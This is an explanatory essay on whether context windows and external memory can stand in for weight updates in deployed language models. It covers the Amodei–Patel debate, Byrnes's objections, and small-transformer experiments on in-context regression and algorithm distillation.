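# Whether In-Context Learning and External Memory Can Substitute for Weight Updates

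## What a deployed model can learn without changing its weights

In-context learning and external memory can improve a large language model's performance on a task after release without changing its weights, the numbers in the network set by training. In-context learning is improvement that comes from material in the model's input. External memory is a store outside the model, such as a notes file or a database, from which software copies passages into that input. Deployed models usually run with fixed weights, so they depend on these two methods to learn anything new. Researchers disagree over whether the two methods are enough or whether some learning, especially of new skills, requires updating the weights.

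Suppose a firm uses a language model to draft its invoices. The model learned the general form of an invoice and the arithmetic in training, but not this firm's rule that the 2% discount for early payment applies to goods and never to freight. On an invoice for $1,000 of goods and $60 of freight, the model takes 2% off the total, giving a discount of $21.20 instead of $20. An accountant notices and explains the rule, and the model gets the next draft in that conversation right. Whether it applies the rule in later conversations depends on where the explanation is stored.

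### How a model reads the correction

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. Its context window is the text it can take into account when it produces the next token, including the standing instructions, the conversation so far, any documents and the part of the answer already written. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to a working memory, separate from the model's training data. The largest windows on Anthropic's Claude models hold a million tokens. Anthropic's help page *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens is roughly 2,500 pages.

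Almost all current models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers that a stack of layers revises in turn. In every layer, the weights turn that list into three others: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. In a step called attention, the model compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens up to and including that one, and the closer the match, the more of that token's value it adds to the current one. The token at position *t* receives the sum of *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ over all positions *i* up to *t*, where each share *a*ᵢ is proportional to exp(*q*ₜ·*k*ᵢ/√*d*), the shares add up to one, and *d* is the number of entries in each key. Attention is how the accountant's sentence about freight can change the figure in the discount line a few hundred tokens later. The correction adds to the stock of keys and values without changing the weights that compute queries,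 keys and values.

The software that runs the model stores that stock in the KV cache rather than recomputing it for every new token. The cache grows with each token, which is one reason long inputs take memory as well as time. As a rule, only the model that computed the cache can use it.

Weights change during training. Software compares the model's prediction with the text that actually follows, or scores a whole answer, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. Companies train the model first on enormous bodies of text, then in shorter rounds of fine-tuning, which continues training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. After that, they freeze the weights and release the model. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the magazine Transformer, points out that praising an answer during a chat doesn't change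 the weights. It adds that this is safer for now, because hostile users could easily corrupt a model that updated on all user feedback.

### Five places for the rule

The first place is the context window, where the accountant has already typed the rule. The rule takes effect immediately and needs no setup, but it lasts only as long as the conversation. Apart from chance, a frozen model's answer depends on its weights and the tokens in its context. When the session closes, the application stops sending those tokens, and the weights have not changed. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) observes that, with fixed parameters, what a model acquires in one interaction does not naturally improve its later behaviour. The rule can be lost even sooner in a long session. Near the context limit, software may replace the early turns with a summary, which may omit the part about freight. Accuracy also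 tends to fall as the input gets longer, even when the needed sentence is still there, an effect engineers call context rot.

So something has to write the rule down, and a memory file is the simplest way. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents the procedure. The model requests a new file, and the deploying firm's software creates and stores it. In the next session, the model requests a listing of the memory directory, which in the documentation's example contains one file of customer-service guidelines and one of refund policies. It then requests the file it needs, and the software pastes the contents into the conversation. The model can attend to the contents only after this step. The tool comes with a standing instruction to assume that the context may reset at any moment, which would erase any unrecorded progress. Other products load notes without a request. Anthropic's coding agent Claude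 Code, for example, loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its notes file, whichever comes first, at the start of a session. (An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps.) The file is called a playbook when an agent fills it with lessons and procedures from its own experience and reads it before later tasks.

A short file fits whole into the context window. A firm with 4,000 pages of contracts, price lists and old disputes has about 1.6 million tokens, too many for even the largest Claude window, so it needs a retrieval database. Software searches the database for passages relevant to the current request and puts the best few into the context. In the classical form, called retrieval-augmented generation, somebody else maintains the stored documents. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from agent memory, which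 grows out of the agent's own actions and the feedback on them, but concedes that the boundary has blurred. Retrieval's weakness is that the search can miss the relevant passage. A query about "shipping charges on a part delivery" may match a dozen other passages better than the accountant's note. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a framework for judging such systems, uses the term "functional forgetting" for cases where a record remains in the store but its search rank falls so low that the model no longer sees it.

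The fourth place is an adapter, a small set of trained parameters that engineers add to a frozen model. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which leaves a large matrix of weights *W* unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product the model adds to *W*. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, that can mean training about 65,000 numbers (at a width of eight) instead of the 16.8 million that full training would alter. The firm would need a set of correct invoices and a training run, and it could remove the adapter to restore the old model. Some designs keep training a small module while the model is in use. Google's Titans, according to Transformer, updates a separate memory module whenever it receives surprising input and leaves the core model frozen. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, classifies such modules as "parameterized external memory". That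 name can mislead, because a trained component takes part in the model's computation, and adding or changing one after release is a weight update, however small the component.

Finally, fine-tuning can put the discount rule in the full weights, where it takes up no room in the context window and no search has to find it. One technique, context distillation, trains a model to behave without a given text as it does with that text in view. *Cortex* (2026), which presents a method for consolidating context into added parameters, cautions that storing information internally does not guarantee recall or composition. Training on new material can also damage older abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Nor can anyone check what the model learned by reading its weights. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* gives −0.180, −0.080 and 0.191 as examples of weights,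 and even a specialist would struggle to work out from such numbers what a model was trained for.

Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a conference paper by researchers on continual learning, compare kinds of memory by such properties as how fast an update takes hold, how easily one item comes out again and whether a different model can use the store. For the discount rule, these differences look roughly like this:

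| Where the rule sits | After the session | If the discount rises to 3% | If the firm switches to a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Gone | Type the new figure | Type the rule again |
| Memory file | Stays | Edit one line | Copy the file |
| Retrieval database | Stays, if the search finds it | Edit the record and any summaries of it | Copy the records |
| Adapter | Stays | Train again | Train a new adapter |
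| Full weights | Stays | Train again; the old rule is hard to isolate | Repeat the training |

Text is easily better on these criteria. The paper rates it lower on generalisation, where trained parameters have the advantage because many experiences shape the same parameters, whereas a stored sentence has no wider effect until a model reads it and infers what follows. That rating is the paper's assessment of the kinds of store, and experiments are needed to show how much the difference matters in practice.

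### Facts and skills

A fact is a statement that someone can look up, such as that the discount is 2% and excludes freight. A skill is a procedure that someone must carry out correctly on new cases, such as drawing up this firm's invoices. The two are harder to tell apart when the model has to apply a fact. Suppose a customer takes the discount, pays, and then returns goods with a list price of $100. The accountant's rule doesn't cover returns. The correct credit is $98, because that is what the customer paid for the goods, and the model can work this out only by using the discount rule as part of another procedure.

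*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* sorts memories by use, so the same text is semantic when a model retrieves it as a fact and procedural when retrieved as an instruction. A model that can recall a written procedure may still be unable to execute it, and moving the text into the weights does not remove this difficulty. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) measures the gap between a model that can only repeat a trained-in fact and one that can also reason with it.

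To follow the invoicing rule, the model uses abilities it already has, including calculating percentages, following steps in order and recognizing that a return has occurred. The written lesson only has to specify how to use them. A task is harder to teach this way when its component operations are also new to the model, because the model may lack the abilities that the instructions rely on.

### What a substitute would have to do

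Transformer describes learning as what happens when a model updates its weights, and by that definition a frozen model cannot learn, whatever its notes contain. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces this usage to the field's older setting, which assumed that models learn in a training stage before deployment and store the result in their parameters. The survey's own term, continual capability evolution, also covers memory and skill libraries outside the model, but it requires improvements to persist. Sampling twenty answers and picking the best, for example, may help a model with one question but usually leaves it unchanged for the next.

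A fairer comparison looks at behaviour. For context and external memory to substitute for a weight update, they would have to pass five tests.

The system has to *acquire* the lesson from what the job provides. An accountant's explanation makes this easy, but often the only evidence is a customer who refuses to pay, and someone or something must infer the rule from that. The system also has to *apply* the lesson to new cases, such as the returned goods. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls for testing this with matched runs of the same agent, with its accumulated memory and with that memory reset, so that the effect of a longer prompt or extra computing time is not mistaken for learning.

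The third test is whether the agent *keeps* the lesson. The same framework measures the agent's gain over the reset agent immediately, measures it again after a delay and many other lessons, and divides the later gain by the first. Suppose the reset agent gets 60% of invoices right, while the agent with the note gets 90% right at first and 75% right after three months and two hundred more notes. It has kept 15 of the 30 points it gained, or half. The framework also lists four ways the gain can be lost: the record may be gone, the search may miss it, the model may ignore it, or the model may use it without benefit. Keeping a lesson also includes replacing it when the discount changes.

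The system's learning also has to compound, meaning that later learning builds on earlier learning and competence keeps growing with experience. An assistant that already has the discount rule and the returns procedure should master disputed invoices sooner than one that starts without them. A collection of unconnected notes could pass the other tests and fail this one. Finally, the method has to be affordable. A rule in context adds a little to the cost of every invoice indefinitely, while a rule in the weights requires a training run and perhaps repairs afterwards, so which is cheaper depends on how long the rule is and how often the work calls for it.

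How demanding the tests need to be depends on which claim is being tested. The weak claim is that context and external memory suffice for most paid work, because a frozen model with good notes can learn a typical job well enough, and cheaply enough, to do it. The strong claim is that they suffice for open-ended learning, in which new skills keep building on earlier ones without being limited by what the weights held at release. Transformer quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz making a point close to the weak claim, that models without continual learning would still transform the world. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* leans towards the strong claim with its thesis that memory can serve as the learning machinery while the base model stays unchanged. Dorovatas and colleagues reject the strong claim, arguing that a frozen model cannot adapt to fundamental shifts in its data or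 in its users' needs.

Evidence for the weak claim does little to support the strong one. If an assistant handles invoices for a year from a ten-page file, that supports the weak claim but doesn't show whether the file could ever have taught it to work as a tax lawyer. A single domain where training keeps helping after notes stop helping would refute the strong claim, but might leave nearly all office work unaffected. Both claims depend on a premise that *Cortex* adopts for its own text-based setting, which is that useful experience can take the form of context the model can already use. The weak claim needs this to hold for what ordinary jobs teach, while the strong claim needs it to hold for everything a system might ever have to learn.

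## The argument that longer context is enough, and the main reply

In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, when an AI system would learn a job the way an employee does. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, the lack of continual learning (learning after release) was the first reason Patel gave for expecting general AI later than many people at the leading companies do. Amodei answered that a model with broad training and a long enough context window might not need continual learning.

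### Amodei's case for context

Amodei began with how broader training helps models generalise. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, learned from a narrow body of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web text and began to generalise. He recalled giving a model a list of house prices and floor areas and seeing it continue the pattern, in effect fitting a regression line, although it had never seen that exact exercise. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise too as companies add more kinds of task, so that a model need not practise every skill it will use.

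In-context learning would then supply whatever is specific to the job. Amodei compared it to the way people learn at work, though a little weaker and shorter-lived. A million tokens is a lot by human standards, since he would need days or weeks to read a million words. He cited coding agents as evidence that this is enough. An engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, while an agent reads the code into its context and starts work. He said that users of Claude Code seldom complain that the model hasn't been at the company for a year. If a job needs more than a million tokens, companies can extend the context window. They would have to train models on longer inputs and find the memory to hold the KV cache, which Amodei called engineering problems. Models reportedly lose accuracy on long inputs, which he attributed to training on shorter ones.

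He made this argument tentatively, saying that broad training and in-context learning "may just be enough" but that he did not know for sure and there might be gaps. He was more confident that current methods could earn trillions of dollars. Anthropic was also working on models that learn on the job, and he saw a good chance of success within a year or two. Later in the interview, he went further and said that continual learning might not be a barrier. He compared it to reasoning and other supposed barriers that had disappeared as training grew, but added that this one might be real.

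That comparison is weak evidence because it lists only barriers that were overcome, and Amodei himself counted the need for data as a real barrier. He also runs a company that sells access to frozen models. His position amounts to the weak claim and leaves the strong claim open.

### The video editor and the codebase

Patel's counterexample was his video editors, who learn over several months what the audience likes, what he likes and how to balance the two. Amodei replied that a sufficiently capable system would do the job by looking at the earlier interviews, the online reactions and the history of past edits, and by asking Patel and his staff questions. He thought the obstacle was that models could not yet control a computer reliably, and noted that scores on one computer-use benchmark had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in fifteen months.

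Patel doubted that better computer use would help him. He had tried models on tasks that need only text, such as picking the best clips from a transcript, and rated the results about seven out of ten. A new employee who started at seven would improve with coaching, but Patel had found no way to coach the model over time.

He also attributed the success of coding agents to the codebase, a written memory of the work that few other jobs have. Amodei took this as a concession, because if reading the code gives a model everything that an engineer spends months learning, then context is sufficient for coding. Both men can be right, since they agree that reading can replace months of learning when the necessary knowledge is written down. They disagree about how many jobs leave such a record, or could be made to, which anyone with access to a workplace could investigate.

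Patel also questioned the evidence from coding, citing a trial in which experienced developers believed AI tools had made them faster although their output fell by about 20%. Amodei put the overall speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15% to 20% at the time of the interview, up from 5% six months earlier. Neither figure is strong evidence about learning, because an agent can save time on every task without getting better from one task to the next.

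### How much experience fits in a window

Whether a context window can hold six months of work depends on how the work is recorded. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, estimated the size of two kinds of record.

For a screen recording it assumed two images a second at 250 tokens each, or 500 tokens a second. A million tokens then lasts 2,000 seconds, about 33 minutes. For text it assumed that a worker reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech. At 125 words a minute, the thinking comes to 45,000 words, or 60,000 tokens. The total is 90,000, which Epoch AI rounds up to 100,000 a day. Extending both rates gives these capacities:

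| Size of window | Screen recording | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 33 minutes | 10 days |
| 10 million | 5.6 hours | 100 days |
| 40 million | 22 hours | 400 days |
| 10 billion | 231 days, day and night | About 270 years |

Six months in a job is about 125 working days. A text record of that work would take 12.5 million tokens, roughly twelve times the largest Claude window. A screen recording of the same eight-hour days would take 1.8 billion tokens, 144 times as many as the text. Amodei's estimate that a million tokens can hold "days" of learning is therefore reasonable for someone whose work is reading and writing, but far too generous for work done on a screen.

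Both estimates have problems when applied to Patel's editor. Two images a second would miss the exact frame at which an editor cuts, so even the larger record leaves out part of the craft. The text estimate consists mostly of the editor's thoughts, which nobody has transcribed. An agent's reasoning is already text, so the estimate is more realistic for an agent that learns from its own work than for one that takes over from a person.

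Epoch AI raised a similar objection, that a written summary loses much of the tacit knowledge needed for a task. It suggested that models could use idle time to rework their records, or store them in a learned KV cache instead of text, although training a cache is close to training an adapter. It also warned that models can lose coherence well before their context window is full. It was optimistic about growth, estimating that context lengths were increasing thirtyfold a year. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro already had a million-token window at the time, and the largest Claude windows are still that size. Cost is one obstacle, and Epoch AI reports that it led Google DeepMind to hold back a ten-million-token version of an earlier Gemini.

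### Byrnes's reply: information without understanding

A context window large enough for the whole record would still be of little use if the model could not learn from the window's contents. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made this the main point of his reply to Amodei.

Byrnes's examples of continual learning are the deep Q network, which learned Atari games by trial and error; AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself; and the human brain. Each has a rule that permanently changes its parameters based on experience, and each becomes more competent the longer it runs. The two programs started from random parameters and found strategies that nobody had shown them. In his terms, such systems gain knowledge, meaning new ways of thinking about a subject, whereas longer context windows and better retrieval provide information, which helps a model keep track of what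 is going on. He argues that no set of notes could replace the twenty years a 15-year-old spends becoming a world expert, and that no context could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

He then borrows Amodei's phrase for advanced AI, a "country of geniuses in a data center", and imagines human geniuses sealed in the data centre for the equivalent of a hundred years. He argues that they would come out with new sciences and new schools of philosophy. Frozen language models could match them only if later work could build on ideas that existed nowhere except in the context. Byrnes says a model could "absolutely not" understand, criticise and extend an entirely unfamiliar science from a textbook in its context window. He allows that models might match what the geniuses could do in one minute, because people learn very little in a minute either.

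In a more precise version, developers would remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from the training data, train a model from scratch, and then put linear algebra textbooks in its context. Byrnes says nobody has run this experiment, but predicts that the model would fail on questions the books don't answer directly. The concepts depend on one another: eigenvectors make no sense without matrix multiplication, which makes no sense without matrices. The model produces each token in one forward pass, a single run through its layers, and each layer can build only on the layers below. The number of layers therefore limits how many new ideas can build on one another within a pass. A student's brain changes as she reads, so a sentence that baffled her becomes clear after some weeks, whereas the model rereads it with the same weights every time.

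Byrnes's remaining argument is about whether training could give a model a learning procedure that then runs inside the context. His example is a transformer trained to predict the moves of a deep Q network as that network improves over a million steps, then frozen and left to play ten million more moves. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power would keep improving beyond anything it had seen, because it could search through all possible programs, find the network's learning rule and run it. Training a transformer, however, finds only the closest imitation that fixed weights can compute. To keep improving, the frozen model would have to reproduce, in the temporary numbers it computes while reading, what the original network did by changing its weights millions of times. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out where a large learning algorithm leads is to run it, weight changes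 included.

This last argument supports the data-centre case better than the textbook case. The geniuses have to discover things by long trial and error, but a textbook explains what has already been discovered, so a reader needs far fewer steps to follow it. A model might therefore be able to learn linear algebra from a textbook even if it couldn't invent it. Byrnes's case against the textbook depends on the limit to depth, and his critics concentrated on that.

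### Objections and answers

One critic replied that writing removes the limit. A model can reach a conclusion in its upper layers, write it down as tokens, and process those tokens from the bottom layer up on the next pass. If it worked out what a matrix is and wrote an explanation suited to itself, the stored keys and values for that explanation could substitute for changed weights. Reinforcement learning could reward explanations that helped later. Byrnes answered that such notes only lengthen the textbook, and the model still has to make sense of all of it on every pass. In his view, no text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that had never encountered a matrix.

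The critic conceded that current models do this badly, but thought there might be an explanation good enough for a near-future model. He added that automating AI research may not require learning anything as deep as a new branch of mathematics, because models already know the relevant fields from training. He and Byrnes disagree about how much a good note shortens the next reading. A person who has understood a definition can use the term without unpacking it again, and Byrnes's argument fails to the extent that a model's notes have the same effect.

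Another critic asked why an agent that records facts in a database and looks them up when needed should not count as learning. Byrnes responded by imagining Grog, an adult from 30,000 BC who is given a thousand modern textbooks and told to design a cheaper laser scanner, but cannot follow the first line of a laser safety manual. The critic pointed out that a language model, unlike Grog, already understands most of what people have written. Byrnes agreed, and said that a person of today would be as helpless as Grog with the textbooks of 2100. This narrows his claim considerably, since it does not apply to jobs that only combine familiar ideas in a new way, as the invoicing rule does.

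A harder question for Byrnes was why anyone should trust his prediction, when the same reasoning ten years earlier would have ruled out models that can navigate an unfamiliar codebase for eight hours. He replied that those tasks don't involve learning, because someone who had read billions of lines of code could do them by recombining what they already knew. That may be correct, but it also lets him call any success recombination after the fact. The linear algebra experiment avoids this problem because it specifies in advance what the model has never seen.

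Critics also cited experiments in which transformers learned from records of other agents learning. One critic said that in one of these experiments the transformer had surpassed the agent it imitated. Byrnes noticed that the graph showed only that agent's first 31 episodes, while the transformer had probably trained on much longer records, and the critic withdrew the claim. Byrnes compared the result to watching a friend take twenty tries to beat a video game and then using the friend's strategy to win in two. The same critic also cited a system that adapts to tasks unlike those in its training, though it did not beat good agents trained specifically for those tasks.

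Others blamed the transformer itself. A network that carries a very large internal state from one step to the next could in principle simulate another network's weights and the rule for updating them. Byrnes accepted this but doubted that training would ever find such a solution, or that anyone could afford to run it. He expects that someone will eventually build continual learning, and that it will change weights.

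### Compression

A related argument is that learning is compression. *Why We Need Continual Learning* (Aubakirova and Bornstein, 2026), an essay for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with investments in the field, traces this argument to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. During training, a model must compress a huge amount of text into a limited number of weights. It cannot keep everything, so it has to find patterns, which carry over to new cases. After release, developers stop this process and attach a store of documents instead. The essay compares the result to an infinite filing cabinet that stores every fact without learning anything. It also quotes Sutskever's description of a superintelligent 15-year-old, a keen student who knows little and becomes a doctor or a programmer through trial and error on the job.

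The filing cabinet is a poor analogy for these systems, because a language model reads the files and can generalise from them. An agent that condenses a month of work into a page of lessons is also compressing information, as text. The essay acknowledges that in-context learning works and that software around the model already compresses context, but objects that engineers design this compression by hand when models might learn to do it better.

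Aubakirova and Bornstein also argue that some knowledge cannot be put into words, such as the texture that distinguishes a tumour from a harmless artefact in a scan, and that it can therefore be stored only in the weights. But many models accept images and sound as tokens, so a hospital could place labelled scans in the context window without describing them. Experiments would have to determine whether a model learns the distinction as well from scans in its context as from training on them.

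Their example of discovery is Fermat's Last Theorem, which went unproved for over 350 years until Andrew Wiles, after seven years of work, devised new techniques to prove it. They admit that the story could support either side, and Aubakirova and Bornstein call the question empirical. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and that Anthropic had used Claude to cut the machine-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the proof holds, it is evidence against the idea that new mathematics requires learning in the weights, provided that Claude's weights stayed fixed during the work and the decisive ideas were not Alpoge's.

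### Better notes instead of new weights

The opposing proposal is called prosaic continual learning. At the end of each task, the model writes a few short memories that stay in its context permanently and longer documentation that it can open when needed. On this view, current models do this only moderately well because it is hard to judge which parts of what they know a fresh copy would lack. Developers could train this ability directly by giving the notes to new copies of the model, testing those copies on similar and dissimilar tasks, and rewarding the original model according to their results, with a penalty for long notes.

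Its example of the capacity uses invented figures. A million-token window that reserves half its space for the current task leaves 500,000 tokens for memories. Ten tasks a day, each adding 1,000 tokens of notes, would fill that space in 50 days. By then the company might have released a better model, which would receive the notes, condense them and continue the work.

The proposal is a sketch with no supporting experiment, and it depends on weight updates more than its name implies. The author says that gains in intelligence would come only with each new release, and so through training. Between releases, the author claims, a worker's copy of the model needs no updates of its own for most practical purposes. This is compatible with Byrnes's argument, which concerns a sealed data centre that receives no new releases.

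Supporters of weight updates have kept their position since. The reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed argue in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast episode from about October 2026, that the world is far more complex than any agent, so every agent must constantly revise its picture of it. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The two have founded a company to build such agents, so they have as much at stake as Amodei. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, an opinion column from the same month, predicts that AI companies will release models that update their own weights, and gives the hypothetical example of one that learns from every correction a law partner makes to an associate's draft.

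In-context learning and weight updates may also work together. In the 2026 ICML talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan presented tests of whether a model that uses context to recognise its current task can direct weight updates more precisely and so forget less.

### Which premises experiments can test

Most of the premises in this dispute are open to experiment, though several of the tests would be expensive:

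| Premise | Who relies on it | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Most jobs leave enough of a record to learn from | Amodei | Give an agent all the records of a job and compare it on new cases with an employee of six months' standing |
| A longer window brings more learning | Amodei | Add more work history in stages and see whether results on new tasks keep rising |
| A frozen model cannot master a deep stack of new concepts | Byrnes | Withhold linear algebra from training, or invent a subject whose definitions build on one another two, five or ten deep |
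| A frozen imitator cannot outgrow its teacher | Byrnes | End the teacher's record before it stops improving and see whether the imitator passes it |
| Some patterns can live only in weights | Aubakirova and Bornstein | Show a model labelled scans in context, train a copy on the same scans, and compare |
| Notes can carry a job from one release to the next | The prosaic proposal | Run each new model with and without the inherited notes |

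Testing a model on the invented subject is the easiest way to check Byrnes's argument, because it needs no new model. If accuracy collapsed at a certain depth however many notes the model wrote, that would support him, but steady accuracy at ten levels would count heavily against him. The scenario of a century in a sealed data centre cannot be tested, and no result will settle whether looking things up counts as learning.

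Patel also asked Amodei how long it would be before Patel had no preference between a human editor and an AI editor that had each worked for him for six months. Amodei guessed one to three years, which means by February 2029, and called it roughly a 50/50 hunch. Even if he is right, the AI editor alone won't show that longer context was enough, because he also expects models that learn on the job to arrive within that time.

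## Small transformers that learn a regression rule in context

Byrnes's argument depends on whether a network with frozen weights can run a learning algorithm. Researchers have studied this mostly in small transformers trained from scratch on lists of numbers. The usual task is linear regression, in which the network sees pairs of inputs and outputs and must work out the rule that connects them. The best possible method for this task is known, so researchers can measure how far the network falls short of it.

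### Learning rules that training never showed

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million weights. They built each training prompt from a hidden rule *w*, a list of 20 random numbers. Each input *x* was another such list, and its output was *w*·*x*, the sum of the products of matching entries. The prompt listed input-output pairs, and the network predicted each output from its input and the earlier pairs. Every prompt used a new rule, so training covered 32 million rules in 500,000 steps.

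The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network on new rules. Twenty examples are enough to determine a rule's 20 unknown numbers. The standard method, least squares, chooses the rule with the smallest total squared error on the examples, so it makes no error with 20 or more. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1.

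The network can't have done this by remembering its training rules. Even if it had stored all 32 million and picked the best match, its error would have been about 0.2, several hundred times what Garg and colleagues measured. When they trained on only 10,000 rules, where the best match would give an error of 0.5, the network was still about as accurate. It must have computed each new rule from the examples in its context.

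The method also worked for more complicated rules. A transformer trained on small neural networks could predict the output of a new one from 100 examples with an error of 0.17. Training a network from scratch on the same 100 examples by gradient descent gave the same error, so in this case in-context learning did as well as updating weights. On decision trees, the transformer's error was 0.12, against 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used tree-learning program. That comparison favors the transformer because it had trained on millions of trees that all branched on whether a number was positive. XGBoost's error fell to 0.31 when it received only the signs of the numbers.

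### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

These results don't explain how the network finds the rule. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a mechanism. It proves that one simplified attention layer can have exactly the same effect on a prediction as one step of gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in training.

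The proof is easiest to follow for a rule with a single number, *y* = *wx*. The squared error on the examples is

*L*(*w*) = ½ Σ (*wx*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

and its slope is Σ (*wx*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)*x*ᵢ. A step of size *η* moves *w* against the slope, by *η* Σ (*y*ᵢ − *wx*ᵢ)*x*ᵢ. The prediction for a query *x*_q therefore changes by

*η* Σ (*y*ᵢ − *wx*ᵢ)(*x*ᵢ*x*_q).

This sum has the form of attention. Each example contributes its current error, *y*ᵢ − *wx*ᵢ, multiplied by the match between its input and the query. An attention layer computes the same thing if its keys and queries copy the inputs and ignore the outputs, its values compute the errors, and a final matrix multiplies the total by *η*. This design, called linear attention, differs from standard attention only in that it uses the matches directly instead of exponentiating them and scaling the results to add up to one.

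Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), *w* starts at 0, the step size is 0.1 and the query is 3. The initial errors are 2 and 4.

| Route | From (1, 2) | From (2, 4) | Sum | Times 0.1 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2 × 1 = 2 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 10 | *w* = 1 | 1 × 3 = 3.0 |
| Linear attention | 2 × (1 × 3) = 6 | 4 × (2 × 3) = 24 | 30 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

(The paper averages the error over the examples instead of adding it up, so with two examples its step size would have to be 0.2 to give the same figures.)

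The true rule is *y* = 2*x*, so the right answer for *x* = 3 is 6, and one step gets halfway there. A second layer can continue because the first also subtracts the new rule's prediction from each example's output, which turns (1, 2) into (1, 1) and (2, 4) into (2, 2). The second layer repeats the operation on these remainders and adds 1.5, for a prediction of 4.5. A third adds 0.75. Only the temporary numbers passed from layer to layer change during this process, while the stored weights stay the same.

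To test whether training produces the weights that the proof shows exist, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression tasks and inspected it. Its predictions on 10,000 test tasks were nearly the same as those of one gradient step. After a simple rescaling, its weight matrices matched the constructed ones, and an equal mixture of the two worked as well as either. Deeper networks did somewhat better than one plain gradient step per layer, but matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs between steps. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that Ahn and colleagues showed theoretically that the best possible weights for this kind of transformer carry out one gradient step with adjusted directions.

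The agreement was weaker with ordinary attention. The construction also assumes that each input arrives in the same token as its output. When the researchers put inputs and outputs in separate tokens, a two-layer network performed only one step, apparently because it used its first layer to pair them up. A network can perform at most roughly one step per layer, and a large model has a few dozen to perhaps a hundred layers. Byrnes therefore accepts that the result shows context can imitate a few weight updates, but doubts that it can imitate millions.

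*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) found that a small transformer trained to output the least-squares answer computed it mainly with a direct formula, using the step that rescales numbers between layers. The experiment covered only a very simple case, but it shows that a network can learn from its context without taking gradient steps.

### Whether language models learn this way

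The networks in these experiments trained only on regression prompts, whereas a language model trains on text and picks up in-context learning as a by-product. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue that the regression results show what some transformer could do but give little evidence of how language models work. They tested this on LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with seven billion weights.

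More than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed layer's key and query matrices are zero, while LLaMA's matrices are far denser. This rules out only the literal construction, because von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out that only the products of the matrices need to match, and dense matrices can have the same products.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether the order of the examples matters. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order, but LLaMA's answers changed when they shuffled eight examples. Its answers changed more than those of copies fine-tuned with variants of gradient descent that can themselves depend on order. So the model was not running exact batch gradient descent. It could still have been running an approximate version, which could depend on order because each token can attend only to the tokens before it.

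They also compared learning from examples in context with fine-tuning on the same examples. The model favoured different output words under the two methods, and its answers were usually better in context. On four language-classification tasks, fine-tuning on eight examples produced accuracies of 36% to 49%. Fine-tuning on 512 examples raised accuracy to 65% to 75%, comparable to what the model achieved in context with only a few. Their explanation is that the model recognises the task from the examples in context and applies what it has already learned about it, whereas fine-tuning on so few examples overfits.

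The comparison is an imperfect test of the theory. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned for 200 passes over the examples, while the theory predicts a few steps on some small model inside the large one. They tried updating parts of single layers to approximate this small model, but could not search every possible part. *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a May 2026 review, still calls the one-step-per-layer hypothesis debated.

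For a deployed model, whether it works out a new rule or recognises an old one matters more than whether the mechanism is gradient descent. Recognition is fast and needs few examples, but it fails when the model has not learned a matching rule in training. *In-Context Learning for Diagram Code Generation* (2026) cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that in-context learning fails when a language model cannot retrieve a relevant type of task from its training.

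### Learning by trial and error

A regression prompt supplies the right answers, whereas the learners in Byrnes's examples had to find them. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, tested whether a transformer could pick up trial-and-error learning from records of other programs doing it. They ran ordinary reinforcement learning programs, which update their weights, on many separate tasks and saved the actions and rewards from the first attempts through to mastery. They collected 2,000 of these histories in simple grid rooms and 4,000 in a simulated water maze. Then they trained a transformer to predict the next action from a stretch of history that spanned several attempts. Because the recorded programs keep improving, an accurate prediction has to be slightly better than the actions in that stretch.

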